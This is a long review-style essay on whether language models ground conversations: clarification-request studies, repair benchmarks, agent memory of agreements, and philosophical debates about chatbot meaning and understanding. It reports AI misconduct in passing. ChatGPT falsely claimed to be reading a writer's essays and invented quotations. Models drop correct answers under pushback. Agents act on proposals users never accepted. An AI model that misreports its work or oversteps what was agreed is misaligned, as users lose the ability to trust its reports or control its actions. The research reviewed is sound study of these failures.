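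Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model rewarded only for correct guesses wrote slightly longer messages as the game went on. When Vaduguru and colleagues tested a model rewarded only for brevity, with another model as listener, its messages became so short that the listener did little better than chance. The ordinary models' long descriptions therefore seem to result more from what developers reward than from a fixed limit on what such programs can do.

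It is harder to say whether the trained model has made a conceptual pact, because Vaduguru and colleagues did not test it with a new listener partway through a game, the way Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested people. One could run that test on a trained model by leaving the first conversation in its input and telling it that somebody new had joined. If it kept using "the ice skater", it would have learned to shorten its descriptions without keeping track of who had agreed to them.

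## Chat logs and dialogue tests: do language models check that they have understood?

In a matching task, researchers know which card the director wants. When someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter, only the user knows what the letter should say. Researchers who study ordinary chats have therefore mostly counted grounding acts, such as acknowledging or asking for clarification, and compared how often models and people do so.

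### A model in the expert's place

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 written conversations in which an expert offered emotional support, taught English, or tried to persuade somebody to give to charity. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave the conversation so far to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and had it write the next message, so that the model and the expert were responding to the same history.

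The researchers counted three acts. A clarification request checks what the other person meant, and a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counted only if the message did nothing else. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. The table shows the share of the expert's messages that contained each act.

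| Setting | Follow-up: people | Follow-up: GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: people | Acknowledgement: GPT-3.5 | Clarification: people | Clarification: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching English | 12.0% | 11.6% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

On average, GPT-3.5 was 77.5 per cent less likely than a person to produce a grounding act. In one lesson, a student says they are the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?", which gives the student a chance to correct the guess. GPT-3.5 congratulates the student and says that leading a class is a big responsibility, a reply that would fit almost any kind of class leader.

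Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the definition, which excludes an acknowledgement if the same message goes on to say something else. GPT-3.5 tended to write something like "That's wonderful to hear!" and then carry on in the same message. The gap also depends on the setting, since the model asked nearly as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did.

The model rarely used grounding acts at the same points in a conversation as the person had. Their agreement on when to ask for clarification was no better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.002). Given a prompt designed to fix the problem, the model asked follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its emotional support messages, well above the human rate, but clarification requests reached only about 1 per cent and their timing still didn't match people's.

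Shaikh and colleagues also looked for the cause in training. Developers usually train a model on example answers, then train it further on people's choices between alternative answers. The first step did not improve grounding, and they report that the second reduced it. One plausible reason is that people comparing two single replies see that a question delays the answer, but don't see the better answer it would have led to.

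Their figures for two versions of Mistral, an open model, are less clear. After preference training, follow-up questions in emotional support fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent, so the total went up. The timing of all three acts became less like people's, though the margins of error were wide.

### What users do in real chats

A second team led by Shaikh analysed logs of real use in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). The logs came from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. For comparison, the team used MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which one person played the assistant for another.

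Users asked for or offered clarification in 6 per cent of their turns, and the models in 2 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. On this measure, the models clarified as often as people doing the same job, and the difference came from users having more to clear up. The comparison is rough, however, because the conversations were about different things.

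Other differences are harder to dismiss. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", in 18 per cent of their turns with a chatbot but only 3 per cent with a person. In WildChat, users began 10.7 per cent of sessions by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

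Shaikh and colleagues also report that the models produced too many acknowledgements, which they think give users a false sense of being understood. The earlier study had found too few. The later study counted "I understand" at the start of a long answer as an acknowledgement, along with repeating part of the request, so the same habit could lower a model's score in one study and raise it in the other.

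About 12 per cent of first turns in WildChat contained a sign of trouble, but after one such turn the chance of another was 30 per cent. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a difficult request or a user who writes unclearly would produce the same pattern even if it did not.

### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages, from the WildChat logs. They first trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user would build on the answer, correct it, or clear something up. They then chose messages for which the prediction was confident and right, and added others that seemed to need no further discussion. To pass, a model must ask a follow-up question, ask for clarification, or do neither, depending on the type of message.

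The ready-made models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice and about what a program that never asked questions would have scored. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 25 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27. The models correctly handled 96 per cent of the messages that needed no question, but only about 2 per cent of the rest.

It is less certain whether the messages needed a clarifying question. "I need to remove a heart" clearly needs one, because the user might be a surgeon or someone editing a picture. "What causes tailbone pain?" is also listed as needing clarification. A doctor would ask about symptoms, but a list of common causes would be a sensible reply too. The categories depend on how people reacted to OpenAI's older models, and the program that predicted those reactions scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

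Shaikh and colleagues then used their predictor to decide when to add an instruction to ask. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54 per cent. So even a small model can ask when told to, but it relied on the predictor for the harder task of deciding when. A predictor of the same kind had also selected the test messages, so part of the gain may only reflect agreement between the two predictors.

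### The same count in different states

Suppose that two chatbots each ask for clarification in two turns out of a hundred. One asks about the only two messages that have more than one likely meaning, and is in State 3 throughout. The other asks about two clear messages and misreads the ambiguous ones, so it is in State 2 for those. Counting requests for clarification would not distinguish these chatbots. Nor would it distinguish a chatbot that always understands from one that never detects its mistakes, if neither ever asks.

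A high count of clarification requests is also hard to interpret, because people often ask for clarification when they have already understood, as Schlöder and Fernández found in recorded meetings. Acknowledgements are even weaker evidence, since a program can print "I understand" before every answer. These counts measure displayed understanding, which is only one of the three demands on a listener. Shaikh and colleagues caution that their use of the term grounding does not imply "that LLMs possess genuine understanding".

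To find out whether a model has reached State 3, a researcher has to know what the user meant, and then see whether the model behaves differently when the user means something else.

### Learning to ask from other people's conversations

If models ask for clarification at the wrong times, developers might train them on transcripts of people who ask at the right times. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, doubt that this can work. In their example, Bob asks what Alice is looking at. Alice says that magpies are building a nest outside, and Bob replies "Building what?" Somebody else might have said "Awesome!" or "I saw that". The transcript records what Bob asked, but not what he had missed or why he thought it worth asking. A model trained on such transcripts is an overhearer that can learn from only one person's reaction to each situation.

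They ran a small pilot with a game in which one player tells another how to rebuild a picture from clip art. Three people looked at 90 moments from recorded games and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked in half of them. One of the three would have asked 36 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent. Their average agreement with each other was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, and it fell to 0.06 when the researchers included the original player's decisions.

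Three volunteers are too few to show how much people differ, and in Shaikh and colleagues' first study, the human annotators of emotional support conversations agreed more about clarification, with an agreement score of 0.48. But if people generally disagree as much as these volunteers did, copying one person's choices is a poor way for a model to learn when to ask, and matching them is a poor test of whether it has learned. Madureira and Schlangen suggest that models should learn by taking part in conversations, where they can discover what happens when they ask and when they don't.

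### How often newer models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them, so failing to notice an ambiguity can't fully explain why models ask so little. Between 80 and 95 per cent of their responses gave an answer without asking a clarifying question. The Claude models asked most often.

Agents, which carry out tasks instead of just replying, ask more questions in some cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how often three models, all since replaced by newer ones, asked questions while doing tasks for a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work. GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions, but Claude, which asked more selectively, got better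 results, though this may be because the models differ in other ways.

More questions don't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model trained to ask about software tasks, with rewards for relevant questions that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, and results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions rose. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several ways to train or prompt an agent, and finds that agents with similar asking rates can differ greatly in how well they judge whether an instruction needs a question. Its own agent asked questions in response to 86 per cent of the vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84 per cent of all instructions.

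*CONTRA* (2026) tests more exactly whether a question is worth asking. The system writes programs for different possible answers to the question, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. This is close to Abbaschian's definition, in which a difference in meaning matters only if it changes what the listener does. In *CONTRA*'s comparison, models that decided for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions, while an older method that also compared programs asked many unnecessary ones.

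*SWE-Clar* (2026) measures how well recent coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, understand a client's requirements. A simulated client gives each agent incomplete requirements, and the agent can ask about them. The test then scores how well the agent answers questions about what the client wants and, separately, whether its software passes every acceptance test. This is a better measure than the number of questions an agent asks, because an agent that worked out the requirements without asking could still score well.

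### When a guess is good enough

A clarifying question is unnecessary if a model correctly guesses what the user means. If Ann and Bob have been talking about Connie all morning, Bob would only waste time by asking who "she" is. Clark and Schaefer also list a fitting answer as evidence of understanding. When a user asks how to convert one type of text string to another in the programming language Rust, working code is better evidence than "Do you mean the Rust language?" *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, gives credit for inferring what the user wants straight away as well as for asking good questions.

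The same reasoning could explain some of the corrections in the chat logs, which appeared in 18 per cent of turns. A chatbot writes a draft in seconds, so a user may save effort by sending a vague request and fixing the result. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described something similar in conversation, where speakers offered a name they were unsure of and let the listener correct it.

But this works only if the user can see that the guess was wrong. A user can easily tell that a cover letter is for the wrong job. In the agent study, GPT-5.2 asked whether to use figures for the first quarter of the financial year or the calendar year. If an agent picks the wrong quarter without asking, the finished report looks like a correct one, and the user may find out too late.

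Failing to ask about a recognized ambiguity is not always poor judgment, because a question can take more of the user's time than an occasional wrong guess. A fair test would have to measure the time lost to each, which counting questions does not do.

### After the user objects

If a model guesses wrongly, the user can still start a repair. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, tried this with GPT-3.5. They wrote "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke", and the chatbot said it was sorry about the violin. They then tried several different corrections, each from this same point in the conversation. When they mentioned only the small pieces of glass, the chatbot switched to the bottle without noting that it had changed its interpretation. When they wrote that "the other thing broke", it apologized for the misunderstanding but described somebody dropping a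 bottle.

In another exchange, Pütz and Esposito asked the chatbot whether 9,791 is a prime number, and it wrongly said no. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologized and said yes. When they asked whether it was now sure, it went back to no. They conclude that the chatbot takes part in repair without grasping what the repair is about, and is right only by accident. A few examples from one old model can't support such a general conclusion, but they do show that a model's apology for a misunderstanding isn't evidence that it has found the misunderstanding.

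Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested repair on a much larger scale. They gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. After each answer, they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether that answer was correct, or suggested that the answer should be 36.

The models answered 85 to 98 per cent of the solvable problems correctly, but replied appropriately to only 18 to 45 per cent of the impossible ones. Many of the wrong replies pointed out the flaw in the problem but still gave a number. An automatic classifier found such a warning in about 70 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong replies.

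The models responded differently when the user objected. GPT-4o kept more than 99 per cent of its correct answers to solvable problems, but it kept nearly three quarters of its wrong ones and corrected only about 5 to 10 per cent. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but after "Are you sure?" it kept only 57 per cent of its right ones. It had solved 95 per cent of these problems at first, so asking "Are you sure?" after each of 1,000 such problems would lose about 410 right answers and correct about 30 wrong ones.

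Claude kept 98 per cent of its right answers to solvable problems. When it had wrongly answered an impossible problem, it gave an appropriate reply in 34 to 46 per cent of cases after a neutral question, but in only 13 per cent when the user suggested 36 as the answer. A user who doesn't know how one of these models usually behaves can tell little about whether it has understood an objection from whether it changes its answer.

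### Using what the partners have established

RIFTS covers only the first reply, while Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle tracks a person and a model through a whole task. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in an audit of eleven benchmarks. They found that none of the benchmarks scored whether a reply helps the user check it.

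In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, 40 people each worked with GPT-4.1 on four puzzles. A helper could see a pattern of four pieces, and a worker had to build it by choosing from 24 pieces. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

Pairs did better when the helper could see the work. When the helper couldn't, the pairs made fewer clarification requests and repairs, whereas Clark and Krych's Lego builders and directors had checked more in that situation. The pairs with GPT-4.1 didn't become more accurate with practice in either condition. When one participant asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress and went on to the next piece, when it could have asked the participant to describe the arrangement.

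GPT-4.1 also lost track of corrections. One helper told it to rotate a cream piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. Participants adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. It referred to pieces by number because its software needed the numbers to move them, and some participants started using the numbers too, even though they had to remember which piece each one meant. Poelitz and colleagues stress that other models may behave differently.

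*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use earlier parts of a conversation to work out what somebody is referring to. In 2024, some of the same researchers had found that models could perform certain grounding acts when everything they needed was in the last few utterances. Mohapatra and colleagues say that a model creates an "illusion of grounding" when it acknowledges each remark but can't use it later.

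One test has 400 questions about recorded conversations in which people looked for each other in a building or compared two pictures. To answer one about the sofa "in the second house that I visited", a model must follow the order of events and keep track of who went where. People answered 87.5 per cent correctly in a validation study. With the whole conversation available, the best of five open models scored 56 per cent in its best category, questions about where things were. On questions about what the speakers had only implied, no model scored above 40 per cent.

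Real conversations can be too long for a model to process at once, so developers store a summary or retrieve a few relevant excerpts. Models often scored lower with these than with the full conversation. On questions about location in the search game, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38 per cent with the full conversation, 26 per cent with a summary, and 6 or 16 per cent with excerpts, depending on how the software chose them. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and much larger ones may do better. But the questions measure whether a model can use what the speakers said, which cannot be measured by counting acknowledgements.

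### What an agent remembers as agreed

A personal agent working for someone over months also has to remember what they agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with pairs of invented histories. For example, the agent might offer in both histories to decline all future sales pitches, and the user accepts in one but moves on without responding in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

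An agent scored a point only if it did the right thing in both versions, so one that always acted or always asked would score nothing. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and small models from three other developers. They gave each model no history, the full history, or one of four memory systems that store selected information from past conversations. The best of the 24 combinations got 23 per cent of the pairs right, slightly below the 25 per cent that an agent choosing at random between acting and asking would average.

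The agents assumed that something becomes common ground unless somebody objects, an assumption that Clark and Schaefer rejected. More memory could make this worse. When Chen and colleagues added the assistant's proposals to one memory system, the share of ignored proposals that Qwen3.8-Flash acted on rose from 26 to 53 per cent. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored ignored proposals, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

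Lost information explains only some of the failures. When the full history was available, the agent had the evidence it needed in 71 per cent of its errors. DeepSeek's model was much better at using information about which proposals the user had accepted than at finding it in the conversation. When the researchers gave it this information outright, it got 43 per cent of the pairs right without reasoning and 73 per cent with it, compared with 6 and 16 per cent when it had to work this out from the full history.

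Chen and colleagues describe all of this as grounding, but their test concerns agreement more than understanding. A user who ignores an offer may still have understood it. The failure is at Level 4 of Clark's ladder, where the listener considers a proposal, because the agent wrongly treats the offer as taken up. Clark and Schaefer use "acceptance" to mean only accepting that one has understood.

Their remedy resembles the table in Traum's planning agent. A separate record lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The software checks this record before the agent does anything important. With the full history, the remedy raised DeepSeek's score from 6 to 56 per cent and Qwen's from 13 to 49.

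Real users are usually less clear than the invented ones. In WildChat, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24 per cent of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 per cent only implicitly, for instance by carrying on as if the matter were settled. The agents they tested responded in much the same way whether a user had ignored a proposal or implicitly accepted it.

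## Arguments over whether a language model can understand a speaker

A coding agent that correctly answered every question about a client's wishes would pass any test of State 3 described so far, but some philosophers and linguists would still deny that it understood the client. Clark and Schaefer define State 3 as B having understood what A meant by u. They were writing about people and didn't need to say what understanding consists of, so their definition doesn't resolve the disagreement.

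*Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. Models can infer the intended meaning, that the speaker doesn't think much of the colleague. According to the textbook, the field remains deeply divided over whether a model that draws this inference understands what it reads.

### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot understand language. As Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, recount their thought experiment, a hyper-intelligent octopus taps into a line over which two people exchange messages. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually, out of loneliness, it poses as one of them. The trouble comes when the other person asks how to use some sticks to fend off a bear.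 The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand an utterance is to get from its form to what the speaker intended to convey.
2. What speakers intend to convey mostly concerns things outside language.
3. A system trained only on text has nothing but form to learn from, and form alone doesn't reveal what lies outside it.
4. Such a system therefore can't learn to understand.

The first premise follows their definition of understanding, which *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) summarizes as the link between linguistic form and the speaker's communicative intent. Understanding in this sense is very close to State 3. If the argument is sound, a model trained on text never gets beyond State 2, however good its answers are.

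Sahlgren and Carlsson reply that there are different types of understanding. Suppose somebody carrying a heavy load walks up to a closed door and calls out "Door!" A listener who points at it and says "Yes, it is" has the types needed to use the word and find the object, but lacks the type needed to recognize the request for help. Sahlgren and Carlsson see no reason why the structural type that a model learns from text shouldn't count as real. They may be right about the word "understanding". But this listener is in State 2, and they accept that Bender and Koller's definition fits the type of understanding the listener lacks.

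They also think the definition has an absurd consequence, because a scripted restaurant-booking program that sorts people's replies into a few intents would understand more than a language model that reads almost as well as a person. This is less absurd if understanding means State 3, because the booking program, like the slide-changing program Presenter, may cover everything its users are likely to mean.

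Their reply to the third premise is better. An octopus that had seen only two people's messages would be helpless, but one that had also spent 20 years connected to a transatlantic internet cable might say something useful about bears and sticks. It still couldn't recognize a bear, but the person under attack needs it only to work out that she is in danger, has only sticks, and wants instructions at once. People have written a great deal about what others want in such situations, so how much a system can learn about intentions from text is an empirical question.

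The evidence since 2020 has mostly gone against Bender and Koller on this point. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models infer many things that speakers only imply. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) concludes from experiments that models aren't limited to superficial statistical patterns. It also finds that they fall back heavily on producing plausible text when different kinds of plausibility conflict, which is consistent with GPT-3.5's generic congratulations to the student who led the class.

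### Borrowed reference

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen respond differently to the octopus thought experiment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) retell their example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano. She reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is about Peano, but it is false because Gödel proved incompleteness. She can refer to Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him.

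Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, because its training text consists of words that people have used to talk about things, and this history fixes what the words refer to. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists related accounts by Cappelen and Dever and by Grindrod, on which a system's outputs can have content even though the system has no mental states.

If this is right, it removes one obstacle to State 3, since a listener whose words referred to nothing could hardly understand a remark about Peano. A community can fix who "Peano" refers to, but it can't supply everything a listener needs. When Ann says "She's leaving", Bob has to work out that she means Connie, because the history of the word "she" doesn't settle who it refers to.

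### Cameras, microphones and the Chinese room

The octopus argument applies only to systems trained on text alone, and many current models also learn from images and speech. Sahlgren and Carlsson expected such training to give a model at least a visual understanding of a word like "door". Seeing connects words with objects, but to be in State 3, a listener must also know which object the speaker means. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 could see every basket and still sometimes chose the wrong one after the director had answered its question.

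In *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) agree with an earlier argument that links to perception are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to have meaning. People have unreliable perception and memory, and they make up for this by negotiating with each other.

Evidence from inside models has a similar limit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for conceptual understanding, such as connecting "cat" with "mammal", and for an internal model of facts that the system can update when the world changes. Bob could have both kinds of understanding of Connie, her job and her marriage, and still misunderstand what Ann means.

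The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980, is more sweeping than the octopus argument. A person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, so well that people outside the room take the answers for a native speaker's. The person understands none of the messages, and Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding. On this argument, better training data or a camera wouldn't give a machine understanding, and no test could show that it understands, because the people outside the room already get perfect answers. Someone who accepts Searle's conclusion can still use the states to compare two chatbots, but will take "State 3" to mean only that a chatbot behaves as if it understood.

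### Understanding without accepting

Suppose that a model does work out what a user means. In Clark and Schaefer's theory it must still accept the contribution, and Grice's account of meaning creates a difficulty here:

1. A listener accepts a contribution by giving evidence of having understood it.
2. Evidence such as "m", "oh" or a paraphrase is something the listener means.
3. To mean something, in Grice's sense, one must intend the audience to recognize one's intention.
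4. A machine without intentions therefore can't accept a contribution, even one that it has understood.

The second premise is true of only some evidence. Other evidence is like Grice's photograph, which didn't depend on anyone recognizing the man's intention. When a builder puts the right Lego block in the right place, the director can see that the instruction worked, whatever the builder intends. "M-hm" is more like Grice's drawing, which worked only if the viewer recognized the intention behind it.

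So if a chatbot has no intentions, its "I understand" loses most of its value as evidence, but the working software or correct booking it produces does not. By Clark and Schaefer's definition, a listener *accepts* a request by giving evidence that he has understood it, on the assumption that the speaker will register this evidence and conclude that he has understood. A machine that assumes nothing about the speaker does not meet this definition, however good its evidence is.

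### Are a chatbot's words meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the output of language models is meaningless, including a chatbot's "I understand." They reason that an utterance has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has intentions of the right kind, and that language models can't have such intentions.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They think most people would say that she has said something false, even though her listeners, who can see that it is a cricket bat, could charitably take her words in the sense that makes them true. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat her sentence was about. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could mean anything in some possible language, and a speaker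 has to pick out one set of conventions. The intentions needn't be conscious plans, since it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

They base the second premise on how models work. A model's tokens often don't match units of meaning. Each token has a fixed numerical code, so "bat" has the same code whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens. The same kind of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans, and they argue that nothing in a language model registers that its numbers stand for words.

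They also imagine a community whose language, English*, looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same internal settings as one trained on English and give the same replies, so they conclude that the model can't be responding to meaning. But the thought experiment requires people to write exactly what English speakers write while talking about something else entirely. In the actual world, people write "the bat flew out of the cave" because of what bats do, so the patterns in the text carry information about bats.

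Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend the opposite conclusion. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, in a 2025 book, reject the third and call ChatGPT a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people. Stone and Stojnić accept the third because developers train chatbots to produce replies that human raters would prefer, and nothing in this training consistently favours getting a particular proposition across to the current user. Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim, for people as well as for chatbots.

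Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. The speaker didn't intend to use the word "rats", but the sentence is still meaningful and false, and would lose a point in a quiz. On their account, a sound is an instance of a word, and has its conventional meaning, because the speaker's language system selected that word, which has a history going back to whoever coined it. They argue that chatbots also select words with such histories, and that chatbots' outputs follow the conventions of English much as a chess program's outputs are moves in chess.

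Stone and Stojnić apply this even to words like "she". Philosophers usually hold that the speaker's intention determines what such words refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the two actions are being compared. Stone and Stojnić treat this as a rule of the language because people can't override it at will. Kehler found that people reject "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", although the speaker obviously means Thatcher.

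The example of Sita's bat doesn't settle which theory is right, because Stone and Stojnić can say that her sentence is false since her language system selected the word for the animal, without appealing to her intentions. The two papers also disagree about how models represent words, and here Stone and Stojnić have the stronger case. Each token starts with one fixed code, but later steps of the calculation change it to reflect the surrounding words. In a trained model, the code for "racket" changes one way near "tennis" and "serve", and another way near "din" and "banging". A model can therefore represent which sense is in play, though this doesn't show that it intends either.

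### What the doctor meant

Stone and Stojnić's conclusion settles little about State 3, as one of their examples shows. Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He glances at his watch, points to Room 9, and says "She should receive her medication in two hours". But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the sentence had its own meaning, which the nurse understood correctly, and that Dr X meant something else.

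The nurse was in State 2 by Clark and Schaefer's definition. A chatbot could likewise get the meaning of every sentence right and still not understand its user. Stone and Stojnić don't claim otherwise, and they say explicitly that they are not asking whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it produces that sentence. Their argument therefore implies that "I understand" has its ordinary meaning when a chatbot produces it, but not that the chatbot means it.

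This is still useful, because a meaningful sentence can be false. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing some to show a literary agent. ChatGPT praised them. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays, so in Clark and Schaefer's terms it was in State 0 for them, while its messages offered evidence of State 3, understanding.

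Stone and Stojnić can call ChatGPT's reply false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that it meant nothing, and that Guinzburg supplied a false meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. They compare this to reading a sentence in the trail an ant left in the sand. They call meaning supplied in this way "ersatz meaning", and add that it often helps people learn true things. On either view, Guinzburg needed to check the quotations.

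### Is a chatbot a speaker?

Even if a chatbot's sentences have meaning, the chatbot may not be the one speaking. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to make a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that it is raining can't then say that it isn't, and has to be ready to answer "How do you know?" Piwek doesn't rely on the argument that chatbots lack intentions, because training them to follow instructions arguably gives them implicit goals, and people often make up accounts of their own intentions afterwards.

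Piwek argues that a speaker cares how others assess what she says, and that chatbots don't. When Piwek challenged chatbots about the product of two large numbers, Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong, and ChatGPT offered to recompute after every challenge. Piwek uses the term "chatbot conceit" for designing a text generator to appear to be a speaker.

These were quick trials in 2024, and the behaviour has not proved general. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' maths tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always stood by its correct answers to solvable problems. Piwek could answer that holding one's ground isn't the same as caring, but if so, the test with large numbers wasn't evidence of a lack of caring either.

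Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, starts from two claims that are each plausible. The first is that nothing in a chatbot's design gives us reason to credit it with beliefs or intentions, and the second is that chatbots can hold sophisticated conversations. If both are true, theories that explain conversation by the partners' beliefs, including Grice's and Stalnaker's, are missing something.

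In Connolly's example, a chatbot asks him about a long, boring film. He replies "I was delighted when the credits started rolling", and the chatbot responds as though it knows he didn't like it. As Connolly reads Grice's theory, a speaker implies something only if the audience presumes that he is being cooperative and supposes that he believes the thing implied. If a chatbot can't presume or suppose anything, then Connolly implied nothing, and nobody can imply anything to a chatbot.

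This would have an odd effect on State 3. If Connolly implied nothing, a chatbot that took him to have loved the film would have made no mistake about what he implied. It seems better to say that he meant that he disliked the film, and that the chatbot's reply fitted this. Grice's conditions allow this on a looser reading, which requires that one would *have to* suppose that the speaker disliked the film to see him as cooperative, and that the speaker thinks the audience can work this out. A user can think that a chatbot can work it out, and be right, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

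In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton considers the argument that language models lack linguistic competence because it requires communicative intentions, which they don't have. Leighton agrees that they lack these intentions but denies that competence always requires them. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit is using language, but she probably has no intention about how her parent will recognize what she intends. Much small talk isn't meant to make anyone believe anything.

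According to Leighton, models take part in language because they can take up what somebody says, repair misunderstandings and accept corrections. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Eiffel Tower, and says "I meant Paris, Texas". The model apologizes and describes the town's replica of the tower, which has a cowboy hat on top. Mentioning the hat is good evidence that the model has now identified the right Paris. The apology shows little, since GPT-3.5 apologized to Pütz and Esposito without finding its mistake.

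On this view, models lack responsibility. They adjust to the norms of conversation without recognizing themselves as bound by them, so developers, deployers and users are responsible for commitments made in the models' words. Leighton points out that a corrected model may repeat its mistake once the conversation is reset, and that a stored memory gives it access to its earlier statements without making it responsible for them. This is a stronger reason not to treat a model as a responsible adviser than to deny that it was in State 3, which concerns one utterance at one time. A person with severe memory loss can understand a correction and still need it again the next day.

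### Does mutual belief require minds?

The grounding criterion is harder for a machine to meet than State 3, because both partners must believe that the listener has understood. *On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) describes what a system would need to do its share of the grounding. It needs knowledge of the language and the world, a model of the situation under discussion, a record of what the partners have said, and a model of its partner that marks which of these the two share. It must also update all of this while the partner is speaking, so that it can step in when something goes wrong. None of this obviously requires a mind, and engineers built parts of it in the 1990s.

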